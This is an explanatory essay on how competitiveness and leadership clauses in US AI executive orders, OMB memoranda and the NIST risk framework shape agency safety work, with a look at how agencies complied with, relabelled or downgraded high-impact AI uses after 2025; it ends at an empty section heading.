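# How competitiveness clauses in AI legislation shape what safety gets operationalized

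## What a competitiveness clause is and how it reaches an agency

Many governments that write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) want the technology to be safe, and they also want their country to lead the world in it, or at least to grow richer by using it. Laws, presidential orders and national strategies often state both aims together and leave a ministry or agency to work out what each one requires.

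A competitiveness clause is a passage in such a text that makes national leadership, growth, innovation or adoption of AI an official aim. The safety aim next to it is usually vague. It could mean that a developer must test a model before releasing it, that a hospital must monitor its diagnostic software, that a government laboratory checks whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or that office workers learn when not to trust a chatbot. Somebody has to operationalize safety, which means choosing specific tasks that someone can carry out and check. The dispute is over whether a competitiveness clause changes which tasks an agency picks.

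### Where the clause sits

The force of a clause depends a good deal on where it appears in the text. It is weakest in a statement of purpose, which gives reasons but doesn't order anyone to act. President Donald Trump's December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with such a statement. Its claim that American leadership in AI will promote national and economic security does not, by itself, require officials to do anything.

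An operative provision is the part of a text that orders someone to do something. A leadership aim can appear in one, for instance in an instruction to find and suspend every rule that slows the industry.

The clause can also work as a test that an agency must apply before it acts. Under section 108 of the United Kingdom's *Deregulation Act 2015*, a regulator must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth", and must consider the importance of acting only when action is needed and proportionate. According to the Act's explanatory notes, this duty was introduced because a review had found that regulators tended to treat growth as subsidiary to their statutory duties. The United States has had a softer version for AI. In memorandum M-21-06, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2020), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, told them to assess the effect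 on AI innovation and growth when deciding whether and how to regulate. This kind of test doesn't repeal any safety duty, but it adds a hurdle to each new safety measure that doesn't apply to leaving things as they are.

### From text to practice

A competitiveness clause must go through several steps before a developer or user would notice any effect. An operative provision must first turn the clause's purpose into an instruction. The text then assigns the work to a named official or agency, often with a deadline. That body (the implementing agency) writes guidance, which is usually where a word like "safe" gets a definition and a checklist. Following the guidance takes money and people with the right skills. The last step is enforcement, where those who ignore the guidance may face a fine, a lost contract, an audit or no consequence.

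Safety measures can drop out at any of these points. For example, a legislature can require incident reports without funding staff to read them. Safety measures can also survive when the headline suggests they were dropped, because an agency has kept its old guidance under a new cover page. The purpose statement alone is therefore a poor guide to what a law did.

### The leadership sentence of Executive Order 14179

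An executive order is an instruction from the US president to the federal government. Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 23 January 2025. The order's policy, a single sentence in section 2, is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote national security, a competitive economy and "human flourishing".

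The leadership sentence is part of a policy statement, but two later sections give it force. Section 4 gave a group of White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan to achieve the policy. Section 5 made the policy a test for existing agency actions. It told three of the advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. They had to identify any action that was, or might be, inconsistent with the section 2 policy or an obstacle to it, which is a low bar. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as appropriate and within the law, and grant every available exemption until the changes were final. OMB had 60 days to revise two 2024 memoranda to fit the policy.

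OMB issued its new guidance in April 2025, some days late. The action plan followed on 23 July. *Artificial Authority* (Estrada, 2025), a law review article on the order, counts more than 90 policy actions in the plan. The order provides no funding of its own, since section 6 makes its implementation depend on appropriations. Outsiders cannot enforce the order either, because under the same section it creates no right enforceable in court.

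The order contains no safety aim, though national security comes closest. The word "safe" appears in it once, in the title of Biden's order. "Human flourishing", read generously, might include not being harmed, but no section turns that phrase into a separate task. The order also calls for systems free from ideological bias, which concerns content rather than injury.

The order leaves safety to older law. Section 6 preserves the authority that statutes grant to agencies, and *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes a few relevant ones. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on, among other things, how agencies can find and reduce discriminatory effects and unintended consequences. The Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorization for 2023, required safeguards for privacy and civil rights in federal AI contracts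 and an inventory of AI uses from most agencies. OMB's replacement guidance, memorandum M-25-21, cites both acts alongside the leadership order.

These statutes cover the government's own use of AI, so they are deployer safeguards, meaning safety requirements on an organisation that uses a system. Developer duties, meaning requirements on those who build models, had almost no statutory backing. The Congressional Research Service found no federal law establishing broad powers to regulate the development or use of AI. Safety work based only on Biden's order was therefore much more exposed to the section 5 review. This work included the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed in June 2025.

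### Why an agency with two aims may neglect one

Sometimes a government gives both aims to one agency, which is called a dual mandate. Dual mandates are much older than AI. In *Too Many Things to Do*, a study of American agencies with several goals, Biber (2009) mentions the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to develop air transport and keep it safe, and the Food and Drug Administration, which has to approve drugs quickly and make sure they are safe and effective. Biber predicts that an agency will underperform on a goal that is hard to measure when work on it interferes with a goal that is easier to measure.

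The reasoning comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a principal, such as an employer or a legislature, who gives an agent several tasks and rewards the agent according to measured results. Its standard example is a schoolteacher whose pay depends on test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity, so the teacher drills basic skills.

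In the simplest version, the agent's cost depends only on total effort, C(t₁ + t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the efforts on two tasks. The agent works on both tasks only if the marginal reward is the same for each: α₁ = α₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂). If nobody can measure the first task, its reward α₁ is zero, and any positive reward for the second task leads the agent to put all effort into it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of this type pays a fixed wage with no bonus. An agent on a fixed wage is still willing to do some work and doesn't care how it is divided between the tasks, so the agent can follow instructions.

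A hypothetical AI agency has ten staff-weeks to divide between promoting adoption and testing for safety. Each week of promotion adds one point to the scorecard that the budget committee reads, because new users are easy to count. Each week of safety testing adds 0.2 points, because prevented accidents are hard to count. The example assumes that the true value to the public is the number of weeks spent on promotion multiplied by the number spent on testing, so the public gains nothing from widely used but untested systems or from well-tested systems that nobody uses.

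| Weeks on adoption | Weeks on safety | Score the committee sees | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6.0 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 8.4 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |

An agency that wants a larger budget moves down the table. Its staff need not be lazy or beholden to industry. The point Biber stresses most is that the distortion can arise even when the agency shares its principal's goals.

The result depends on the assumption that the two tasks compete. If each week of safety work also won over enough wary customers to add a full point for adoption, it would score 1.2, and the agency would do safety work to raise its adoption figures. The public argument over AI regulation is largely about whether safety and leadership compete or help each other. The Congressional Research Service reports that one camp believes federal rules would build trust and so support innovation, and another believes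 they would stifle innovation while foreign competition speeds up. The agency's choice in the model depends on which camp is right, but the model can't be used to determine that.

Biber's main example of the theory is the US Forest Service. Congress gave it explicit duties towards wildlife and recreation in 1960 and added more environmental requirements in 1976, yet the Service kept raising timber output through the 1980s. It judged its staff by timber quotas and was slow to gather information on the spotted owl, a bird that depends on old forest. Biber acknowledges that congressional appropriations committees and the Reagan administration were pressing for more timber, so the Service may have been doing what they wanted. This objection also has some force for AI, because an agency that lets safety work lapse under an order like 14179 may be obeying the order rather than shirking its duties.

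Broader data give the theory mixed support. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, compared 144 US federal agencies using OMB's ratings of how well programmes met their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 points out of 100, compared with 56.9 for the rest, and a gap of about that size remained after controls for funding and political leaning. But within those 38 agencies, regulatory programmes did no worse than the others (49.0 compared with 48.2). If mixed agencies systematically sacrificed regulation to promotion, one would expect their regulatory programmes to score lower. The ratings may have missed such a gap, since agencies helped set the goals and a regulator that aimed low could still score well. Still, the finding is some reason to doubt that safety always loses to other goals.

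In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) found that agencies with many programmes struggle largely because they are more likely to have to "support and restrain the same target". An agency that both promotes AI companies and tests their models is in this position. Congress once dealt with a similar conflict by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission, giving nuclear safety to one body and development to another. Carrigan warns that separation also has drawbacks, such as poor coordination.

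### Four questions and a definition of narrowing

Cases from different legal systems are hard to compare unless one asks the same things of each. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Who must act? It may be the developer, the organisation that deploys the system, a government body, or the person at the keyboard.
2. Which harms count? Discrimination in hiring and help with a cyberattack are both safety problems, and a text can cover one and omit the other.
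3. Does the duty bind? Statutory duties with fines, conditions in a contract and voluntary pledges are very different things.
4. What shows that someone carried it out? Published test results, staff in post or an enforcement action would do. An announcement would not.

Executive Order 14179 requires White House advisers and agency heads, as the president's subordinates, to act, but it does not bind companies. The only harm it addresses is harm to American leadership. The action plan and the rewritten guidance show that these officials did much of what the order required.

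Narrowing means that a text requires fewer parties to act for safety, covers fewer harms, or imposes a weaker duty than an earlier law or draft of the same bill did. Without that comparison, a national strategy that treats safety purely as a matter of training could be mistaken for a retreat, even if the country never required anything else. Where no earlier law or draft exists, a comparable agency or country without the clause can serve as the baseline, but this is weaker evidence because countries differ in many other ways.

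Comparing an order with a baseline can still overstate the effect of its competitiveness clause. Biden's order directed more than 100 agency actions, by Estrada's account, and Trump's leadership order directs none on safety. But a different order, number 14148, had revoked Biden's three days before the leadership order, according to the notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Attributing the revocation to the leadership order is a common mistake. The OECD (2026) makes it in its database of AI policies, and Trump's own order of December 2025 gives the same impression. Revocation also left the agencies' existing actions in place, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out, and Brookings judged the new guidance on federal use of AI to be similar to the old. The drop was therefore large in the presidential orders but much smaller,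 at least for federal use of AI, in the instructions that civil servants follow.

One account of what competitiveness clauses do is the user-competence hypothesis: a leadership aim reduces safety to teaching people to use AI well. The multitask model gives some reason to take it seriously, because trained workers are easy to count and training them also promotes adoption. It has at least four rivals:

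- A leadership aim reduces safety to national security testing, meaning government checks of models for cyber, biological, chemical or foreign-influence risks.
- The harms on the list stay the same, but the duties become voluntary, arrive later or cover fewer companies.
- Safety comes through intact, because older statutes, existing staff or public pressure sustain it whatever the clause contains.
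- A change of government produces both the clause and the cuts to safety, and the clause itself does very little.

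## The 2019 US leadership order and the NIST risk framework

The January 2025 leadership order had a predecessor that is now old enough to have a track record. On 11 February 2019, during his first term, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its policy is to preserve and extend the country's scientific, technological and commercial lead in AI.

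Unlike the 2025 order, the 2019 order also covers testing and public trust. One of its five principles is to develop technical standards and "reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI technologies", so that new industries can form and existing ones can adopt AI. Another is to foster public trust and protect civil liberties and privacy, so that the country can benefit fully from AI. Both principles treat safety or trust as a means to adoption, which assumes that safety and trust support adoption and are supported by it.

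The order devotes a principle, an objective and most of section 7 to training, which is more space than it gives to safety. The training is meant to improve productivity, with the stated goal of workers "capable of taking full advantage of the opportunities of AI". The order doesn't present careful users as a safeguard against bad systems, so it gives the user-competence hypothesis little support.

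Congress tied the two aims together more tightly in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Act was part of a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode Trump's veto, which concerned other parts of the bill. Section 5101 gives the initiative four purposes. The first is continued American leadership in AI research and development, and the second is to "lead the world in the development and use of trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The other two are preparing the workforce and coordinating research across agencies. Although it is only a statement of purpose, this wording makes trustworthiness part of what the country is supposed to lead in, so building the most AI would not be enough.

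### The memorandum to regulators

Section 6 of the 2019 order gave OMB 180 days to issue guidance on regulating AI, but OMB took 21 months. Its director, Russell Vought, signed the guidance, memorandum M-21-06, in November 2020 and addressed it to every executive department and the independent regulators. The memorandum covers only AI used outside government.

*Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) asked regulators to consider growth. It also told them to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". If they found a rule unjustified, they could instead use voluntary frameworks, pilot programmes or waivers from existing rules.

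Under the memorandum, regulators should also compare the risk of an AI system with that of whatever it would replace, and if the system lowers the risk, they should presumably permit it. Suppose radiologists miss 6% of tumours, a new diagnostic tool misses 4%, and further testing would get the tool down to 2%. The tool passes the comparison without the further testing. Another of the memorandum's principles calls for the greatest net benefit, so a regulator could still demand the better version, but it would have to show that the extra testing was worth the cost.

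Safety is the ninth of the ten principles in Vought's guidance. He told agencies to encourage attention to safety and security from design through to operation, and to consider how bad actors might exploit AI systems. The guidance also covers discrimination and privacy. Vought accepted that regulation which reduces accidents can build trust and so help an industry grow. In its December 2020 commentary *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, Brookings called the guidance reasoned and its scope reasonable, but worried about its long-term effect on regulation.

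The order also required agencies with regulatory powers to review their authority over AI and send OMB a plan for following the memorandum. OMB told them to publish the plans by 17 May 2021. Each plan had to list the agency's legal powers over AI, the information it collected from companies about AI, the regulatory barriers that outsiders had pointed out, and any rules under consideration. The plans would have been useful for safety as well as growth, because they would have shown which systems each regulator believed it had power over.

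For the Stanford study *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2022) looked for published plans from 41 agencies. They found only five, about 19 months after the deadline.

That percentage may be too harsh, because some of the 41 agencies may not have had to file a plan. The order left the White House's science officials to decide which agencies it covered. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Office of Science and Technology Policy had never told agencies whether they were covered. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that the office also rejected a recommendation to tell them.

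Even so, the auditors found that plans were missing at large departments with obvious regulatory powers, including Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior. All three later gave GAO target dates in December 2024. The follow-up audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports that the Department of Transportation had filed its plan, but none of the other three had carried out GAO's recommendations by July 2025.

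The plans were also supposed to identify barriers to AI, and most agencies didn't do that either. The leadership aim was served no better than the safety aim, so the count doesn't show that growth crowded out safety. It also can't show whether the memorandum discouraged regulation, because an agency could follow the memorandum's main advice by not writing a rule, which would leave nothing to count.

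### The framework that Congress ordered

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, works on measurement and technical standards and has no general power to regulate AI companies. The 2020 Act gave it two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI and required it to update the framework periodically. Congress also listed properties the framework had to define, including safety, security, robustness, privacy, fairness and bias.

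NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 on 26 January 2023, less than four weeks late. It followed several public drafts and workshops, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

The framework takes its definition of safety from an international standard. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state in which "human life, health ...". Someone therefore has to specify where and how the system will run before anyone can call it safe. For example, a triage tool tested on adults hasn't been shown to be safe in a children's ward.

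Safety in this sense is one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The system should also be:

- valid and reliable
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- protective of privacy
- fair, with harmful bias managed

A hiring tool that rejects older applicants could thus be "safe" in NIST's terms and still fail the framework's broader standard.

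The practical part of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides AI risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. These break down into 72 outcomes, some of which fall mainly to the developer and some to the organisation using the system. For a hospital that buys a triage tool, the four functions would work roughly as follows.

1. **Govern.** The developer and the hospital each decide who is responsible for risk, write policies and train staff. The hospital keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans for the failure of software bought from others.
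2. **Map.** The developer describes the tool's purpose and its known limits. The hospital describes its own patients, who will use the tool, and who could be hurt if it is wrong.
3. **Measure.** The developer tests the tool and documents the results. For safety, the intended outcome is a demonstration that the tool is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the tool can fail safely when pushed beyond its knowledge limits. The hospital repeats relevant tests in its own setting.
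4. **Manage.** Each decides whether to go ahead at all. After that, the hospital monitors the tool, gives people a way to appeal or override its output, and keeps the means to switch it off. Both tell those affected about incidents.

The NIST framework addresses safety at the system level. Only a few of its 72 outcomes mention training, always alongside duties to test and monitor.

The framework's weak point is that NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so a company that tolerates a lot of it can follow the framework faithfully and still release a dangerous product. NIST also says the actions it lists are not a checklist, which makes it hard for an outsider to establish that a company has skipped one. The framework is voluntary, as Congress specified, and companies don't have to tell NIST whether they use it, so there is no reliable count of how many do.

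### Revision since 2025

In July 2024 NIST added a profile, or companion guide, on the risks of generative AI, which Biden's 2023 order had called for. Although the order was later revoked, the profile was still on NIST's framework page in June 2026.

NIST is revising the framework. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice on the web page for NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed this among its tasks from the plan, along with national security evaluations and tests of Chinese models for censorship. In August 2026 the agency still described the revision as in progress, and no new version seems to have come out by early December.

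Read literally, the instruction would leave most of the framework unchanged. The clearest target is a category under the govern function about diversity, equity and inclusion in the teams that manage risk. An outcome about the environmental impact of training models might also be removed, though it isn't strictly about climate change. Neither the definition of safety nor the outcome on safety testing mentions any of the three subjects. The revised framework would therefore cover fewer harms than it did in 2023, but it wouldn't reduce safety to user training. A broader reading could do more damage, for instance if NIST also rewrote the generative AI profile, which covers false and misleading content.

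Meanwhile NIST has been adding to its work on system safety. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a new profile on AI in critical infrastructure. It held a workshop in May on handling AI incidents, with more than 400 participants, and the resulting report came out in November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Planned work includes helping model developers prepare for incidents and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the government's new name for AI under a September 2026 order, which left legal definitions unchanged, as Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, points out.)

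NIST traces the incident report to the Action Plan, which suggests that a leadership plan can add to safety work as well as subtract from it. However, the workshop report is modest and non-binding.

### Did the statute make the difference?

NIST wrote the document that Congress named in statute, while a general presidential instruction to regulators produced a handful of plans. Naming a deliverable in a statute may protect safety work in a way that a general instruction doesn't. A president can revoke an order in a day, but only Congress can repeal an Act. In July 2025, GAO still listed developing and updating the framework among the government's current legal requirements.

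The other records from the same period make the conclusion look too strong. The agency plans were a named deliverable, with prescribed contents and a due date, but they had no named author because nobody had told the agencies which of them were covered. The 2019 order also directed NIST, through the Commerce Department, to write a plan for technical standards. That plan needed no statute, and GAO found that Commerce had written it.

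Agencies also fell behind on requirements set by statute. The AI in Government Act of 2020 ordered OMB to issue guidance on federal use of AI, but in December 2023 GAO found that OMB still had not done so. OMB issued the guidance in March 2024 and replaced it a year later with M-25-21, under the new leadership order. Federal law also required the Office of Personnel Management to create or update a job category for AI work, which it had not done by May 2024.

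A better explanation is that the successful tasks went to one body that was good at them. NIST had already written a well-known voluntary framework for cybersecurity. Asking it for one on AI was a much smaller request than asking dozens of regulators to map their own powers.

The framework's survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a voluntary document requires nothing of companies and few have a reason to lobby against it. M-21-06 has survived too, at least formally, since GAO included it in its 2025 review of current requirements.

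The statute may have done more to protect the framework's contents. The list of properties that Congress told NIST to define includes safety, fairness and bias, but not the three subjects marked for removal. The White House may have avoided what the law protects, or it may equally have had no objection to safety testing, in which case the testing didn't need the law's protection. Nobody has tried to remove the safety provisions, so we can't yet tell which explanation is right.

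### The four answers

The case gives different answers for the two documents.

| Question | M-21-06 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Federal regulators | NIST must write and update it. Developers and deployers may use it. |
| Which harms count? | Physical harm, security, privacy and discrimination, weighed against benefits and the risks of existing systems | Danger to life, health, property and the environment, plus security, privacy and bias. The White House has ordered the removal of three subjects. |
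| Does the duty bind? | It is an instruction to agencies, with no stated penalty for ignoring it, and puts no duty on companies. | The statute binds NIST. Use is voluntary. |
| What shows that someone carried it out? | Five published plans from 41 agencies by December 2022, and a later one from Transportation | The 2023 framework and the 2024 profile. There is no reliable count of users. |

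## US agencies' own use of AI under the 2025 leadership order

Companies can ignore NIST's framework, but federal agencies take instructions from OMB. On 3 April 2025 Vought, again OMB's director, signed the revised rules on agencies' own use of AI that Executive Order 14179 had called for. In the rules, titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) and usually called M-25-21, he told agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" but also to stop using risky AI that lacked certain safeguards.

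The Biden administration had set the previous rules in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10. The two memoranda are easy to compare because the same office wrote them for the same agencies about a year apart. Besides its safety rules, M-24-10 also required large agencies to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI use.

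### Which uses are high-impact

The main safeguards in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI. A use is high-impact when the system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. If a benefits office denies a claim mainly because a model scored it as fraudulent, that use is high-impact, even if an official signs the denial. Using a model only to retrieve the claimant's file is not. Many uses fall between these two, and neither memorandum defines how much weight an output must carry to be a principal basis.

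M-25-21 lists 15 categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, immigration risk assessments and federal hiring. The earlier M-24-10 had separate labels for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, each with 14 presumed purposes. The merged list leaves out elections, emotion detection, tenant screening, child custody and student monitoring. Some of these uses may still meet the general definition of high-impact AI, which covers access to housing and education, but agencies no longer have to presume that they do. The definition no longer mentions environmental damage.

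OMB also changed what triggers the presumption. In 2024, the AI only had to "control or significantly influence" a listed decision. Now its output must be a principal basis for the decision, a test that is already half of the definition of high-impact AI. For example, a tool that suggests possible suspects to federal investigators significantly influences whom they investigate, so under the old wording the agency would have had to apply the safeguards or justify an exception. Under the new wording, the agency can decide that the tool only supplies leads, and the presumption doesn't apply.

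### The seven minimum practices

Of the seven practices an agency must carry out for each high-impact use, only one is mainly about the competence of the person operating the system.

| Practice in M-25-21 | Mainly concerns | Change from M-24-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test before deployment and plan how to reduce risks | System | The 2024 text said not to use AI whose tests failed to show benefits and sufficiently reduced risks. |
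| Assess impact, including purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights | System | Independent review is now part of this step. A signature accepting the risk is new. |
| Monitor performance and harmful effects | System | Human review was at least annual and is now "periodic". |
| Train operators to interpret the output and manage risks | Operator | Largely the same |
| Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | System and operator | Agencies no longer have to identify decisions that AI may not take without extra oversight. |
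| Offer human review and appeals, when appropriate | People affected | This now covers all high-impact uses. The 2024 duty covered only rights-impacting ones. |
| Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate | People affected | The 2024 text required agencies to consult affected communities about rights-impacting AI. |

OMB dropped several other protections for individuals. M-24-10 required agencies to tell people when a service used AI that was likely to affect them. For rights-impacting AI, agencies also had to notify anyone who received an adverse decision and, where practicable, let people choose a human alternative. Other laws can still require notice, as OMB noted in answering public comments in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

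The rules on discrimination are less demanding too. Agencies previously had to check whether a rights-impacting system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and stop using it for decisions if they couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. Under M-25-21, their impact assessments must describe any data on protected classes and any planned measures against expected harms such as unlawful discrimination. Agencies must also monitor for possible violations of civil rights law.

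Responsibility for approving a system has also moved. In 2024, the Chief AI Officer (the official in charge of AI at each agency), an oversight board or a testing office had to confirm that a system's expected benefits outweighed its risks. Now an independent reviewer comments, and another official signs to accept the risk. OMB wants that official to be at the lowest appropriate level and preferably accountable for the outcome of the work the AI supports. Such a person knows the work well but may also have the most to gain from launching the tool, a conflict of the kind Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled.

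### Pilots, waivers and downgrades

An agency can avoid some or all of the seven practices in three ways. The first is a new exemption for pilots. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, though OMB sets no numerical limits, and the Chief AI Officer must certify it. People should be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. M-24-10 encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing but didn't exempt them from the rules.

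An agency's Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding, in a written risk assessment, that following the practice would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Biden's M-24-10 used the same words, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes this standard as more permissive than Biden's. Both versions require the officer to report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it each year.

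The rules for downgrades, by contrast, got looser. An agency can decide that a use in a category presumed to be high-impact isn't high-impact. In 2024 only the Chief AI Officer could do this, after a documented risk assessment and with a report to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can do it by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB sees the documents if it asks. Downgrading a use, which removes all seven required practices, therefore takes less work than waiving one of them.

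An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use that lacks a required practice, unless an exemption or waiver applies. M-24-10 had set the deadline for adopting the practices at 1 December 2024. M-25-21 set a new deadline of 3 April 2026, giving agencies 16 more months to adopt mostly the same practices.

### What the statutes protect

The safeguards rest on statute as well as the leadership order, since the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022, in the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director*, also has a competitiveness clause. The Act's first purpose is to encourage AI programmes that enhance US competitiveness, and another is to promote AI adoption in line with privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

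One commenter on the draft of M-24-10 doubted that OMB had the power to make agencies stop using non-compliant AI. OMB replied that both Acts supported the requirement, as did its older authority over government information technology. Revoking an executive order therefore doesn't remove OMB's duty to issue guidance. But OMB chose the definition of high-impact AI and the seven practices, so it can weaken them without asking Congress.

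Some of the statutory support is also temporary. The Advancing American AI Act requires agencies to keep public inventories of their AI uses for only five years, until about the start of 2028. Its provision on safeguards in AI contracts expires in December 2027.

Enforcement falls largely to the executive branch. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, and in 2024 OMB declined to commit to tying agency budgets to compliance. Neither memorandum covers national security systems. For those, Trump signed a separate directive in June 2026 telling military and intelligence agencies to speed up adoption, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It replaced a Biden directive that centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards.

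### What agencies had done by April 2026

The public evidence comes mostly from the inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies nine fields to complete for each fully deployed high-impact use, on topics such as testing, monitoring and appeals. Most of the fields are multiple choice, so they record that an agency says it tested a system but not how the system performed. Agencies don't have to complete the nine fields for uses at the pilot stage.

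FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done by the AI risk management deadline (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Veterans Affairs reported the most progress. It completed the nine fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them.

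The Department of Labor listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents, and said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in progress and no independent review had been completed. The State Department retired one of its three high-impact uses and gave no information about appeals for the other two. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses.

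The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had posted no updated inventories and did not respond to FedScoop. They may have adopted safeguards without publishing them, but OMB had told agencies to update their inventories to reflect compliance. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 170 law enforcement uses of AI at Justice, 54% of that department's inventory, and 86 at Homeland Security. None of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment at the time of Justice's 2025 inventory, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. Justice said the work was under way.

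A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, because the department had known about the deadline for a year. Limited capacity may be a better explanation at small agencies. Langevin found that the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., was still working out its AI procedures.

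### How Energy's duties disappeared

The Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant built into office software, and Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants. The department had listed both as deployed and high-impact, so it had to have all seven practices in place for each product by 3 April, obtain a waiver, or stop using the product. In its April inventory, Energy changed both labels to "not high-impact". This removed the requirement to follow the seven practices, fill in the nine reporting fields, or stop using a product that fell short, without requiring any change to the software or how people used it.

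The new label is probably right for ordinary office work, since a draft email is rarely a principal basis for denying someone a benefit. OMB's reporting instructions list 20 common uses that agencies can report collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code.

But a general assistant can do many tasks. If a manager asks Copilot to rank job applicants and interviews only the top five, its output becomes a principal basis for a hiring decision, and pre-employment screening is one of the presumed categories. That use would need all seven practices, while drafting emails with the same software would not. A single inventory entry for the product can hide this difference. Energy didn't answer FedScoop's request for comment, so it is unclear whether anyone had checked for such uses.

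The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar change to a records management system. Its one deployed high-impact use still didn't meet all the requirements. Waivers were rare. FedScoop describes one at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory for a document search tool, which didn't need a waiver because the department had classed it as not high-impact. Agencies may have asked for few waivers because they complied, or because relabelling uses as not high-impact was easier.

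### Homeland Security's late inventory

The Department of Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. It listed more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had generally completed the risk fields for them, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also found several ways the department had reduced its obligations.

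Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers, gave no reason and erased the risk information it had entered. The department also downgraded its use of a visa database that officers search with facial recognition to detect fraud. It said the output isn't a principal basis for any decision and the tool works as an advanced search function. That could be true, but a false match could still lead an officer to suspect an innocent applicant. The 2024 test of significant influence would have been harder to avoid.

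Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to the pilot stage, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's risk fields, all of which had been marked "in-progress". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) exempts pilots of limited scale and duration, but the inventory didn't explain why this tool qualified.

Other changes went the opposite way. ICE retired a new résumé screening tool and a system, used since 2019, that scored how likely immigrants awaiting case decisions were to abscond. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified one of its screening tools as high-impact and described its safeguards. FedScoop doesn't report why ICE retired the two systems, so it's unclear whether OMB's rules were the reason.

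The inventories are incomplete. A later headline on FedScoop's *AI use case inventory* page reports that the FBI had 139 approved uses, more than twice the number it listed publicly. Some of the gap may be legitimate, since agencies can withhold sensitive entries and group common office uses together. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) adds that agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently and typically describe each use in a single sentence.

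### Privacy gaps in the guidance

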